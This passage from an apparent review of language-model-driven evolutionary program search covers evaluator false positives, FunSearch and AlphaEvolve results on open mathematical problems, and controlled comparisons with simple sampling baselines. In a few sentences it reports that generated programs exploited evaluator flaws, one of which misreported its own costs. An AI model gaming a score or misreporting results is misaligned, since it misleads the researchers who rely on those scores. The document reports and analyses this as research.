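| Only after all five | 100,000 | 32 |

The number of tries a search needs depends mostly on the largest group of changes that must be made together before the score improves. A search can get past small gaps in the score, but if each change has a probability of 0.1, every extra change in the largest group multiplies the number of tries by about ten. More reasoning in each call could greatly reduce that number by making each change more likely. With five changes, raising the probability of each from 0.1 to 0.5 would save 40 tries if every change improves the score, and almost 100,000 if only the complete set does. The claim that longer reasoning adds nothing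 to search is therefore most plausible where the evaluator gives partial credit.

Circle packing seems to be such a problem. In *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026) built an artificial search problem in which a program is a set of concepts and its score is the sum of their values, so each useful concept raises the score by itself. Using simple random edits instead of a language model, the search improved in much the same way as a real search on circle packing. This is only suggestive, since other kinds of problem might produce similar improvement curves.

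Partial credit can also mislead a search. The n/p formula assumes that each accepted step leads toward the solution, but Leleu and colleagues note that high-scoring programs do not always produce good descendants. A small gain now may make a larger one harder to reach, so a score that rises in small steps is not always enough.

Some all-or-nothing tests miss progress that a better evaluator could reward. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives agents points for parts of long computer tasks. For several mid-ranking models, the average score was 0.2 to 0.5 higher than the share of tasks they completed. Selection could use such partial scores to choose between incomplete attempts, but someone must first decide which parts deserve points, which may require knowing roughly what a solution looks like.

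A researcher can keep a proven lemma or a tested component for months before the rest is ready. Models could do this too, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that agents from early 2025 struggled when they lacked clear feedback. So search takes a lot of compute when partial solutions earn no credit, but that doesn't necessarily mean a long-running agent would do better.

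### Evaluators that pass bad candidates

Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 is good, and the evaluator passes every good candidate and 1 in 1,000 bad ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it passes the good one and about ten bad ones, so only about 9% of those that pass are good. Generating more candidates would produce more good ones but wouldn't change that percentage. For 99% of the passing candidates to be good, the evaluator would have to pass no more than about one bad candidate in a million.

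The same evaluator would be excellent for the 100-step task at the start. The model gets 99% of those steps right, and the evaluator would catch nearly all of the wrong ones, so the whole chain would succeed about 99.9% of the time. Discovery needs a much stricter evaluator than execution because good candidates are much rarer. Rejecting good candidates matters less than accepting bad ones, since an evaluator that rejects half of all good candidates only doubles the number of tries.

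Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. However many programs a weak model wrote, those that passed could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model. When the harm from accepting wrong programs was included, the best number of attempts was often below ten. This is probably because problems still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard for the model, so a program that passes later is more likely to be wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that wrongly accepted solutions were more common on harder problems and that more samples did not eliminate them.

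Another check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. Two independent evaluators that each pass 1 bad candidate in 1,000 would both pass only one in a million. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding language-model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges share blind spots. It also reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. An evaluator good enough for one model may therefore be inadequate for a stronger one.

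For some problems, such as cap sets, a nearly perfect check is easy to write. When the evaluator has a flaw, evolutionary search can do worse than the 9% in the example, because a bad candidate with a high score enters the population and the model builds on it. Later candidates may then exploit the same flaw more fully, as has happened in real searches.

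## Demonstrations on open mathematical problems

The best published result on an open mathematical problem gives evolutionary search a fixed standard to beat. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have both beaten many such results. But a new record is hard to interpret by itself, because the old one may have been weak or the user may have supplied the decisive idea.

### Cap sets and matrix multiplication

FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, which 4 of 140 runs found. The previous record was 496. Mathematicians care more about how fast cap sets grow. In a large number of dimensions n, the largest has roughly γ^n points, where γ is a constant they are trying to find. Davis (2024) reports in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* that FunSearch raised the lower bound on γ from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team,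 then noticed a symmetry in the evolved code, and a search restricted to symmetric solutions reached 2.2202. So about four-fifths of the gain came after Ellenberg's idea, which he got from FunSearch's output. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the whole gain closed only about 0.4% of the gap between the bounds.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The standard method uses 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's method the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting in 56 years. The saving grows with size because the method also works on blocks of a larger matrix. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it needs about 10% fewer multiplications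 than Strassen's.

The same paper covers more than 50 problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Novikov and colleagues note that many of the matched constructions were probably already optimal.

### The study of 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem they tried, including those they tried only briefly. Their 67 problems come from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Some had known solutions and tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover them.

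Most of the problems were turned into questions about the largest or smallest possible value of some number, and AlphaEvolve looked for examples with better values. An example can prove a bound in only one direction. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593 equal spheres that touch a central one without overlapping, so the maximum is at least 593. No arrangement could prove that 594 is impossible, and the best known upper bound is 868.

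The evaluator often measured how close a candidate came to a solution. One problem asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch each other. Two such cylinders touch when their axes are 2 apart, so the evaluator added up (2 − distance)² over all pairs. This total is zero only for a solution, and it falls gradually as the arrangement gets closer to one. AlphaEvolve reduced it to about 10^−23 in two hours. Earlier researchers needed about four months of processor time for one solution and one month for another, but they also proved that exact solutions exist, which a very small total does not prove. With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve never got the total below 0.003, which suggests that eight cylinders cannot all touch each other.

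Georgiev and colleagues give no overall count of successes, but they write that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. Based on the individual entries for the 65 numbered problems, it improved on an earlier value in about 23 and clearly fell short of known results in about seven. In most of the others, it matched the literature or failed to refute a conjecture. The figure of 23 is generous because it includes every problem where AlphaEvolve improved at least one value. For example, it includes the problem of placing points so that no three form a small triangle, where AlphaEvolve beat no record for points in a square but beat one for 11 points in an equilateral triangle.

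The improvements varied greatly in size:

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Points on a 100 × 100 grid with no isosceles triangle | 160 | 164 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (smaller is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Autocorrelation inequality, upper bound (smaller is better) | 1.5099 | 1.5032 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem, upper bound (smaller is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
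| Volume of an object that can turn two corners in a corridor | About 1.77 | At least 1.81 |

On some problems, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the known optimum. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, the goal is a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose sum along the positions d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2 for every d. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before its progress slowed, and 380 after Georgiev and colleagues advised it to try sequences in which the term at position mn is the product of the terms at m and n. On an inequality whose exact constant is about 1.568, it reached 1.508 without help and 1.533 with hints. Both results slightly exceed 1.5, which mathematicians had once believed was the constant.

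AlphaEvolve also searched for counterexamples to about ten open conjectures and found none. This is weak evidence about how well the method works, since the conjectures may be true.

### From a construction to a checked proof

A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction. Georgiev and colleagues studied the version on a grid with p points on each side, where p is prime and lines wrap around the edges as in the cap set problem. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

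AlphaEvolve worked on this problem in generalizer mode, so the evaluator ran each program on many primes. In three dimensions, one program produced a set of size

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. The best published bound had the same first two terms, followed by an unspecified term that could grow in proportion to p, so the improvement is slight.

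The search had tested the program only on particular primes. Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, which derived a formula for the size of the set and proved it. They compared the formula with the set's actual size for several primes. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

This worked only because the proof was long but elementary and Lean's library already contained the results it needed. Deep Think's proof for four dimensions involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The formula was also only approximate, so the researchers could not confirm it by comparing it with actual sizes. They checked this proof and the one for five dimensions by hand.

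The four-dimensional set is almost the same as one in the literature. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve the paper that describes it, although the underlying model may have seen it in training. They think a person could have found the set by numerical trial and error, but only with a lot of work. In this case, search replaced the trial and error, and a system that reasons at length about a single problem produced the general proof.

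### Hints, experts and stronger models

A Nikodym set, which is related to a Kakeya set, is a set of grid points such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a two-dimensional grid of q² points, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points when q is the square of a prime. AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that leave out on the order of q log q points, far fewer when q is large.

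Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the experiment with one change. They told AlphaEvolve that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without explaining how to build it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that leave out a small fraction of q^(3/2), and eventually several constructions that matched the known result.

It is unclear why a target alone helped so much. It may have kept the model from refining a poor design, or helped it recall the published construction. But Georgiev and colleagues could give this hint only because they knew the answer. On an open problem, a user would have to guess what is possible, and a wrong guess might waste the search.

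More specific advice helped on other problems:

- A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and the aim is to use as few numbers as possible. AlphaEvolve could not beat the known bound of 2.6571 by itself. After the researchers supplied code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction, it reached 2.6390.
- On the 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle, earlier researchers had suspected that 112 points were possible but had failed to find them in months of attempts. Georgiev and colleagues advised AlphaEvolve that the best sets were probably nearly symmetric, with an off-center axis and most points near the edge. It found 112 after a few days.

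Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better with an expert user than with a non-expert. They present this as an observation from their work, not as the result of a controlled experiment. But on a problem that compares the number of sums in a set with the number of differences, AlphaEvolve raised a bound from 1.060 to 1.122 without any hints.

The choice of model mattered most on the harder problems. The cheap model that was good enough for the autocorrelation inequality never found the most elaborate Nikodym sets, and Georgiev and colleagues report that a cheap model tends to need relatively more calls as problems get harder. They suspect that stronger models have a bigger advantage on problems that need deeper mathematical insight. If so, many calls to a weak model can replace a few calls to a strong one only on fairly easy problems.

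### Results within reach of known ideas

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but had been missed because the right combination of standard ideas took too much time and effort to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new and deep insight.

Other researchers have since improved on some of AlphaEvolve's results with more conventional methods. On one problem about sums and differences, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 integers. Mathematicians then reached 1.1731 by methods closer to those behind the old record. Another problem is to write 1 × 2 × … × N as a product of N factors, with the smallest factor as large as possible. AlphaEvolve improved on an existing program for 20 values of N. An exact method later showed that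 ten of these results were optimal and that the other ten were too low by 1 to 3.

Some results have been harder to beat. Damek Davis tried several optimization methods on the autocorrelation inequality and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's 1.5032. On a related inequality, AlphaEvolve's first bound of 0.8962 was weaker than the 0.9016 that two researchers had obtained with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly move in the direction of fastest improvement. Georgiev and colleagues then let AlphaEvolve run longer. It also came up with gradient-based methods, added other techniques, and reached 0.961.

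A result on the last problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad suggests that search can succeed where longer reasoning fails. The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for one square in each row and column. An easy arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, while the best uses 2,112. Georgiev and colleagues report that Deep Think could not find the best arrangement. AlphaEvolve found it for every tested grid whose side length is a perfect square, as 2025 is. But it could not prove that fewer tiles are impossible, which is the harder half of the problem.

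Mathematicians have also drawn ideas from the constructions. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's Nikodym sets used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyze. The researchers simplified them by hand, added a probabilistic argument, and found a construction that improved on published results in every dimension from three up. They also asked AlphaEvolve to confirm the exact range in which they believed an inequality about polynomials holds. The polynomials it found did not rule out some values that the researchers had thought impossible. The researchers had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions. After correcting this, they proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

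These episodes are evidence that search can help mathematicians. They are weaker evidence that it can replace mathematicians, since people had to recognize what was interesting about the constructions and work out why.

Scores on particular cases can also mislead about the general pattern. In a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve tested primes around a billion and found sets slightly better than the best known growth rate seemed to allow. Georgiev and colleagues traced the gain to an effect that disappears as the numbers grow. The effect fades so slowly that a much larger test might not have revealed this.

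### Davis's criticism of FunSearch

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed FunSearch a few weeks after its release and found the excitement unwarranted. He thought it had contributed no more to mathematics than earlier AI systems had, and he called the technique "one of the most niche and least promising" for mathematical research. He saw essentially no reason to expect it to help with problems in science and engineering.

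Davis's main objection was that the language model in FunSearch is never told what problem it is working on, so even a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use it. He concluded that FunSearch's success is not evidence for or against the model's knowledge of mathematics or its ability to reason.

Davis seems to have been right about FunSearch but too pessimistic about evolutionary search. FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, describes the problem in the prompt and benefits from both expert advice and stronger models, so the flaw was in how FunSearch used the model and could be fixed. Davis also doubted that letting a model invent the program's skeleton would be fruitful. In search mode, however, AlphaEvolve designs whole search programs, and Georgiev and colleagues found that this gave much better results than asking for constructions directly.

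He thought the most interesting part of the project was how Ellenberg learned from FunSearch's code and improved the search. He gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit and warned that AI's successes in mathematics had often been one-offs. The work on Nikodym sets and polynomial inequalities shows that this kind of exchange can happen again, at least when experts run the system.

Davis's doubts about the technique's range have held up better. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch works best with an efficient evaluator, a score that measures degrees of improvement, and a skeleton with one part left to evolve. Davis suspected that it would not work at all without these. AlphaEvolve has relaxed the skeleton requirement but still needs the evaluator and sometimes performs poorly without a smooth score. Researchers have applied the technique to many more problems, including some in engineering,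 but most are of the same kind. Davis's low ranking of the technique may also prove right, now that models have solved open problems by extended reasoning without evolutionary search.

### What a record leaves out

Davis also asked which other problems the FunSearch team had tried, since their paper does not list them. Four successes would be much stronger evidence for the system if the team had tried only four problems than if it had tried 100. The study of 67 problems largely resolves this complaint for AlphaEvolve, although the researchers still chose problems they thought suitable.

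Published results can also leave out failed runs on the same problem. At FunSearch's success rate of 4 in 140, someone who did only ten runs would have had about a 25% chance of finding the cap set of 512 points. Peran and colleagues recommend that researchers report the whole distribution of results instead of only the best one, and label claims from closed systems that outsiders cannot replicate. They count AlphaEvolve's engineering results among these claims because the results depend on Google's own infrastructure.

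The budget matters because most of the effort may go into the last small improvement. Davis obtained figures for FunSearch's best run on admissible sets, the building blocks for large cap sets. The starting function scored 1,161 points below the optimum. The best function was 468 points below after 840 calls and 75 below after 88,548 calls. Reaching the optimum took 1,732,100 calls. A team with a twentieth of that budget would have come close but had no record to publish. Outsiders usually cannot make such calculations for AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues often say how many hours a search took, but the only price they give is the few dollars for the autocorrelation inequality.

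*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) tackles AlphaEvolve's circle-packing problem for 12 different numbers of circles (N). Sander's system keeps only the best program so far instead of a population. In each round, the language model Claude Fable 5.1 reads that program, its scores and the last 12 ideas, then writes a complete replacement. For ten values of N between 101 and 114, the system beat the records on Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings, by 2.4% to 5.4%. Sander reports that Packomania accepted the results. The run took about eight hours on a home computer, and the model calls cost $27.72. The paper also provides a log of every step.

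However, the starting program had beaten all ten records before the first model call. The search then raised the total score from 59.39 to 59.98 across all 12 values of N that Sander tried. This increase was less than a quarter of the gain over the old records.

The old records were weak. The one for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101 circles, so adding a tiny circle in a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. Sander's system set no record for the other two values of N, 26 and 32, for which AlphaEvolve and later researchers had already improved the packings. The system's returns also diminished quickly, as FunSearch's had. The first five rounds after the starting program cost $4.96 and added 0.57 to the total score, while the remaining nine cost $22.76 and added about 0.02.

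## Controlled experiments on how much the evolutionary procedure adds

Measuring what evolution adds requires a controlled comparison, with the same model, evaluator and budget, between runs that use it and runs that don't. A new record isn't enough evidence, because the improvement may have come from another part of the search. Most of Sander's gain over the old packing records, for instance, came from the starting program. Researchers made several controlled comparisons in 2026, and on many problems a much simpler procedure did about as well as an elaborate one.

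### Two simple baselines against ShinkaEvolve

ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. It balances known good solutions against new ideas when choosing earlier programs for the prompt, and it rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones. According to Sakana AI's paper *ShinkaEvolve*, these features are a large part of why the system needs so few attempts.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared it with two procedures that lack these features:

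- Independent sampling sends the model the same request up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. No call sees what another call produced.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then 20 more, and so on for ten rounds before it starts afresh. After the first round, each prompt includes three programs from the previous round, with their scores. The procedure picks them at random from the programs that ran successfully, so a high score does not improve a program's chances.

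The comparison covered nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, used Gemini 2.5 models and received a prompt with little expert knowledge. The comparison also includes AlphaEvolve's results for reference, but its budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

| Problem | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
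| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Largest to smallest distance among 16 points (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
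| Smallest triangle among 11 points (higher) | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. On two of these problems, every method reached the same value. The win on the kissing number means little, since all three methods fell far short of the 592 spheres known before AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve had a clear advantage on the second autocorrelation inequality, where neither baseline reached even 0.8892, the record before AlphaEvolve.

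The test seems to have been fair to ShinkaEvolve. Its lead author, Robert Lange, helped with the runs, and Gideoni and colleagues adjusted its settings because the defaults were not competitive. But they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a lucky or unlucky run could change the count. The setup also affects the results. In an earlier version of the study, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues reported that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems. In that version, the prompt for circle packing included a function that computed the largest possible radii.

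The baselines also did well outside mathematics. Gideoni and colleagues compared them with AIDE, a search system built for machine-learning competitions, on ten such competitions from Kaggle. Each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six competitions, and independent sampling beat it on two. First drafts almost never ran, so the researchers had both baselines debug each program until it worked. This debugging makes the baselines closer to coding agents than to a series of single model calls.

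Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimization problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark. Each method generated only 50 programs per problem, which gave evolution little chance to build on its early results. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve's strictly sequential search may have committed it to poor directions. They also had the methods design AI agents to answer math questions, but noisy scores misled every automated search.

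### Hints and the choice of search space

ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as putting larger circles near the center. With this prompt, the system found the best known packing in three of three runs. With a prompt that contained little more than the problem and the checking code, it succeeded in one of three. Six runs are too few to prove much. Even if the advice made no difference, there would be a one in five chance that the four successful runs included all three with advice.

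The same advice slightly lowered the scores of both baselines, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt was written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. If so, when each system is tested with its own prompt, the results partly reflect differences between the prompts.

The search space, meaning the candidates that the problem's formulation and evaluator allow, can matter more than either the prompt or the search method. One example is the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function and its Fourier transform, a description of the function as a combination of waves. Each of the two stops taking negative values beyond some distance from zero, and the problem is to find how small the product of these two distances can be. Any function that meets certain conditions gives an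 upper bound.

No program can search all such functions, so the formulation has to specify a family of them. AlphaEvolve used a family from the mathematical literature that combines four polynomials and leaves three numbers to choose. The previous bound was 0.3523, and every method lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then changed the family by rescaling the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and using eight instead of four. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation therefore lowered the bound by about 20 times as much as searching within the old one had.

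The implications for search methods are less clear. A standard optimization program can easily choose three numbers well, so it is not surprising that simple and elaborate searches tied. The same objection applies to another of the study's tests, where all three methods scored 2.514 at packing circles with radii of at most 0.1. Ties in small search spaces don't show that the methods would tie in large ones. The point about formulation doesn't depend on the ties, because a search cannot find anything outside its search space, and in these systems a person decides what that space contains.

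A starting program can also keep a search in the wrong region even if it doesn't rule out other regions. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026), every method tried on sums and differences of sets stopped at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program searched only whole numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. In a separate run, Beck and colleagues removed the starting program, switched to a different model, and told it what good sets look like. The score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's. Because they changed several things at once, the run doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better information.

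### Width, depth and the best of k runs

Even with the formulation fixed, researchers must divide the search budget between width, the number of independent runs, and depth, the number of iterations in each run. A budget of 800 candidates allows 4 runs of 200 iterations or 40 runs of 20. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary systems on five tasks to see which split works best. They made 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination of system and task, using GPT-5 mini.

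People who use these systems normally keep only the best result from all their runs. To calculate how good that result would be with k runs, Oved and colleagues did not need to make new ones. They took every possible group of k runs from the 40, noted the best score in each group, and averaged. There is an exact formula for this. If the n runs have scores x_1 to x_n, sorted from lowest to highest, the expected best of k is

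Σ_j x_j · C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of groups in which x_j is the highest score, because the other k − 1 members must then come from the j − 1 runs below it.

The ranking of two systems can depend on how many runs each gets. Suppose one system scored 1, 2, 3 and 10 in four runs, an average of 4. The six possible pairs of runs have best scores of 2, 3, 3, 10, 10 and 10, so the expected best of two runs is 6.3. A second system that always scores 5 would win a comparison based on one run each but lose a comparison based on the best of two.

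Oved and colleagues found that the ranking of methods can change with the number of runs. On the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, AdaEvolve did best with one run and EvoX did best with 40. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX went from last to first. The Heilbronn result is more reliable, because a later check showed that one of EvoX's top Cloudcast programs had misreported its costs.

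Oved and colleagues compared splits by repeating the calculation with each run's best score after t iterations instead of its final score. The best split varied widely. On PRISM, a task about serving language models efficiently, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22, both at a tenth of the full budget. On Cloudcast, all three systems did best with five to seven fairly long runs. Extra iterations often stopped helping before the end of a run. EvoX's results on PRISM did not improve after 60 iterations, and AdaEvolve's on Cloudcast did not improve after 83. Further iterations cannot lower a run's best score, but they use up calls that could have gone to more runs.

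Xing, He and colleagues (2026) also found in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* that the best way to split compute between runs depends on the task and the model. They improved average scores by 12.3% over the strongest island-based system only by moving model calls between parallel runs. These results make the comparison with ShinkaEvolve harder to interpret, because it spent its $20 on one run of 500 to 800 generations. Several shorter runs might have done better, though nobody could have known the best split in advance.

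### Comparing methods by tokens

Most comparisons give each method the same number of candidates. This favors evolution, whose prompts are longer because they include earlier programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the 600 runs by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. An evolutionary candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. With equal numbers of candidates, evolution uses about six times as much computing.

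When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, after correcting for programs that had exploited a flaw in the scheduling task's evaluator. The other three combinations were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution won by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage "largely vanishes" and that Heilbronn is different because editing a good program keeps improving it.

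That conclusion is too strong for circle packing. With 26 circles, AlphaEvolve's record is only 3.7% above the score of the obvious arrangement. Two of the evolutionary systems beat independent sampling by 4% on this task, so sampling cannot have done much better than the obvious arrangement. The 4% margin is substantial here because it is about as large as the whole gap between a first attempt and a record. On PRISM, though, the results were practically equal.

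Oved and colleagues also had only 8,000 independent samples per task, so they could compare the methods at equal token counts only up to about a fifth of the tokens that the evolutionary runs used. By then, sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution had not. They therefore describe their margins as lower bounds.

The choice of model changes the result too. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again won by 17% to 26% on Heilbronn and by 1% to 7% on circle packing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it won by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast, where it had been about equal with GPT-5 mini. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that control mobile networks, evolution kept improving over 64 candidates, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few. But the study gave both methods the same number of candidates, so evolution probably used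 more tokens.

### Keeping only the best program

Unlike independent sampling, evolutionary systems build on earlier programs and use islands, archives and diversity rules to choose which ones. To test the effect of building on earlier programs without these selection methods, researchers can always edit the best program found so far.

Beck and colleagues used open models on three problems to compare editing the best program so far with always editing the original program, using the same number of model calls. Editing the best program was clearly better on circle packing. Its best packing scored 2.63598, slightly above AlphaEvolve's, and took 7,168 calls to a model with 20 billion parameters. Editing the best program also produced the best single result on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, but made no significant difference on sums and differences of sets. On the Erdős problem, the team then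 added about a dozen features found in more elaborate systems, such as archives and separate populations, none of which helped significantly.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, ran a much larger test. They started with the same simple procedure and added parts of OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and of a system based on tree search. They tested the resulting 30 variants on 12 combinations of model and problem, using 3.1 million model outputs. After correcting for the number of variants, they found none that was significantly better than the simple procedure across the 12 combinations. Full versions of OpenEvolve ranked lowest. Each variant had only five runs per combination, so the test could have missed modest improvements, but it would probably have detected a large and general advantage.

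Some variants did help on particular problems. Gupta and colleagues also found that runs that were ahead at the halfway point usually finished ahead, so they started 12 runs with different procedures and stopped the weakest in stages until one was left. This raised the average score to 85.75%, compared with 84.35% when the same budget was used for five complete runs of the simple procedure. Choosing among runs was therefore more reliable than committing to any one elaborate procedure.

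Always editing the best program still carries the risk, pointed out by Leleu and colleagues, that its descendants may do poorly. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes an experiment in which several AI agents each served as the starting point for three modified versions. In all four groups of agents, the highest-scoring agent was not the one whose descendants improved most. This is partly to be expected, since a good program has less room to improve, and a search depends on how high the descendants eventually score rather than how much they improve.

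*SMCEvolve* (2026) does report a benefit from more careful selection. In a test of packing 21 circles, a selection rule that gradually becomes stricter scored 0.9993, compared with 0.9760 for always taking the best program and 0.9514 for choosing at random. But each score is the best of only three runs. Four of the altered versions of the system in the same test finished at 0.9379, which suggests that they all got stuck at the same packing. The differences in score may largely reflect whether one of the three runs happened to get past it.

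AlphaEvolve's developers are not known to have answered the baseline studies directly, but several of them contributed to a related 2026 paper by George Tsoukalas and others, which Gideoni and colleagues cite. It reports that a very simple evolutionary procedure was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open theorems, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

### Improvement inside a single program

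These results appear to conflict with the FunSearch and AlphaEvolve papers, where removing evolution made the results much worse. Part of the explanation may be that candidates differed in how much searching they could do themselves. A FunSearch priority function cannot search. In the test of the nine mathematical bounds, a candidate could run for five minutes and use standard optimization software, so it could do its own searching, as in AlphaEvolve's search mode. Independent sampling prevents programs from building on earlier ones, but each program can still improve its own solution as it runs.

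This supports the claim that many short calls can reach results that would otherwise take long reasoning, at least on problems like these. Gideoni and colleagues limited the model to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per call, and on some problems the calls did not need access to each other's results. But all of these experiments compare different ways of using short calls, so they do not show how a system that reasons for hours would have done on the same budget.

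The experiments also cannot cleanly separate the contributions of people, sampling and accumulated improvement. Within each comparison, every method used the same formulation and evaluator, so whatever people contributed to these raised all the scores. Only the tests that changed the formulation could detect that contribution, and the large gain on the uncertainty inequality came from one problem. Sampling alone was enough on PRISM with GPT-5 mini, while accumulated improvement mattered on Heilbronn with both models that Oved and colleagues tried.

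Accumulated improvement may matter more in larger searches than these experiments suggest. Each published FunSearch result took about a million programs, whereas Gideoni and colleagues used at most 2,000 per method on each problem. A search that succeeds only after a long series of small improvements would look weak with so few programs. Most of the models were also small or mid-sized. A stronger model might help sampling by solving more problems on the first attempt, or help evolution by making better use of earlier programs.

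## Controlled experiments on short calls and longer reasoning

If longer reasoning adds nothing to a search, a coding agent that spends up to an hour on each candidate should do no better than short calls with the same budget. Several studies in 2026 tested something close to this by putting coding agents inside an evolutionary search, and the agents usually did better. But unlike a single call, a coding agent can also run experiments before it submits a candidate, and those experiments seem to account for most of the advantage.

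### Agents against single calls on circle packing

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built Vesper, an evolutionary system in which a coding agent produces each candidate. The agent has up to an hour to read the code, run it and fix errors. They compared Vesper with OpenEvolve, which makes one model call per candidate, on AlphaEvolve's problem of packing 26 circles. Every version had a budget of 40 million tokens. Each score below is the better of two runs, and the Vesper scores are for versions without two optional parts, a check for evaluator exploits and a database of past attempts.

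| Model | Method | Candidates | Tokens per candidate | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Single calls | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.54142 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Agents | 452 | 89,600 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Single calls | 1,487 | 26,900 | 2.48092 |
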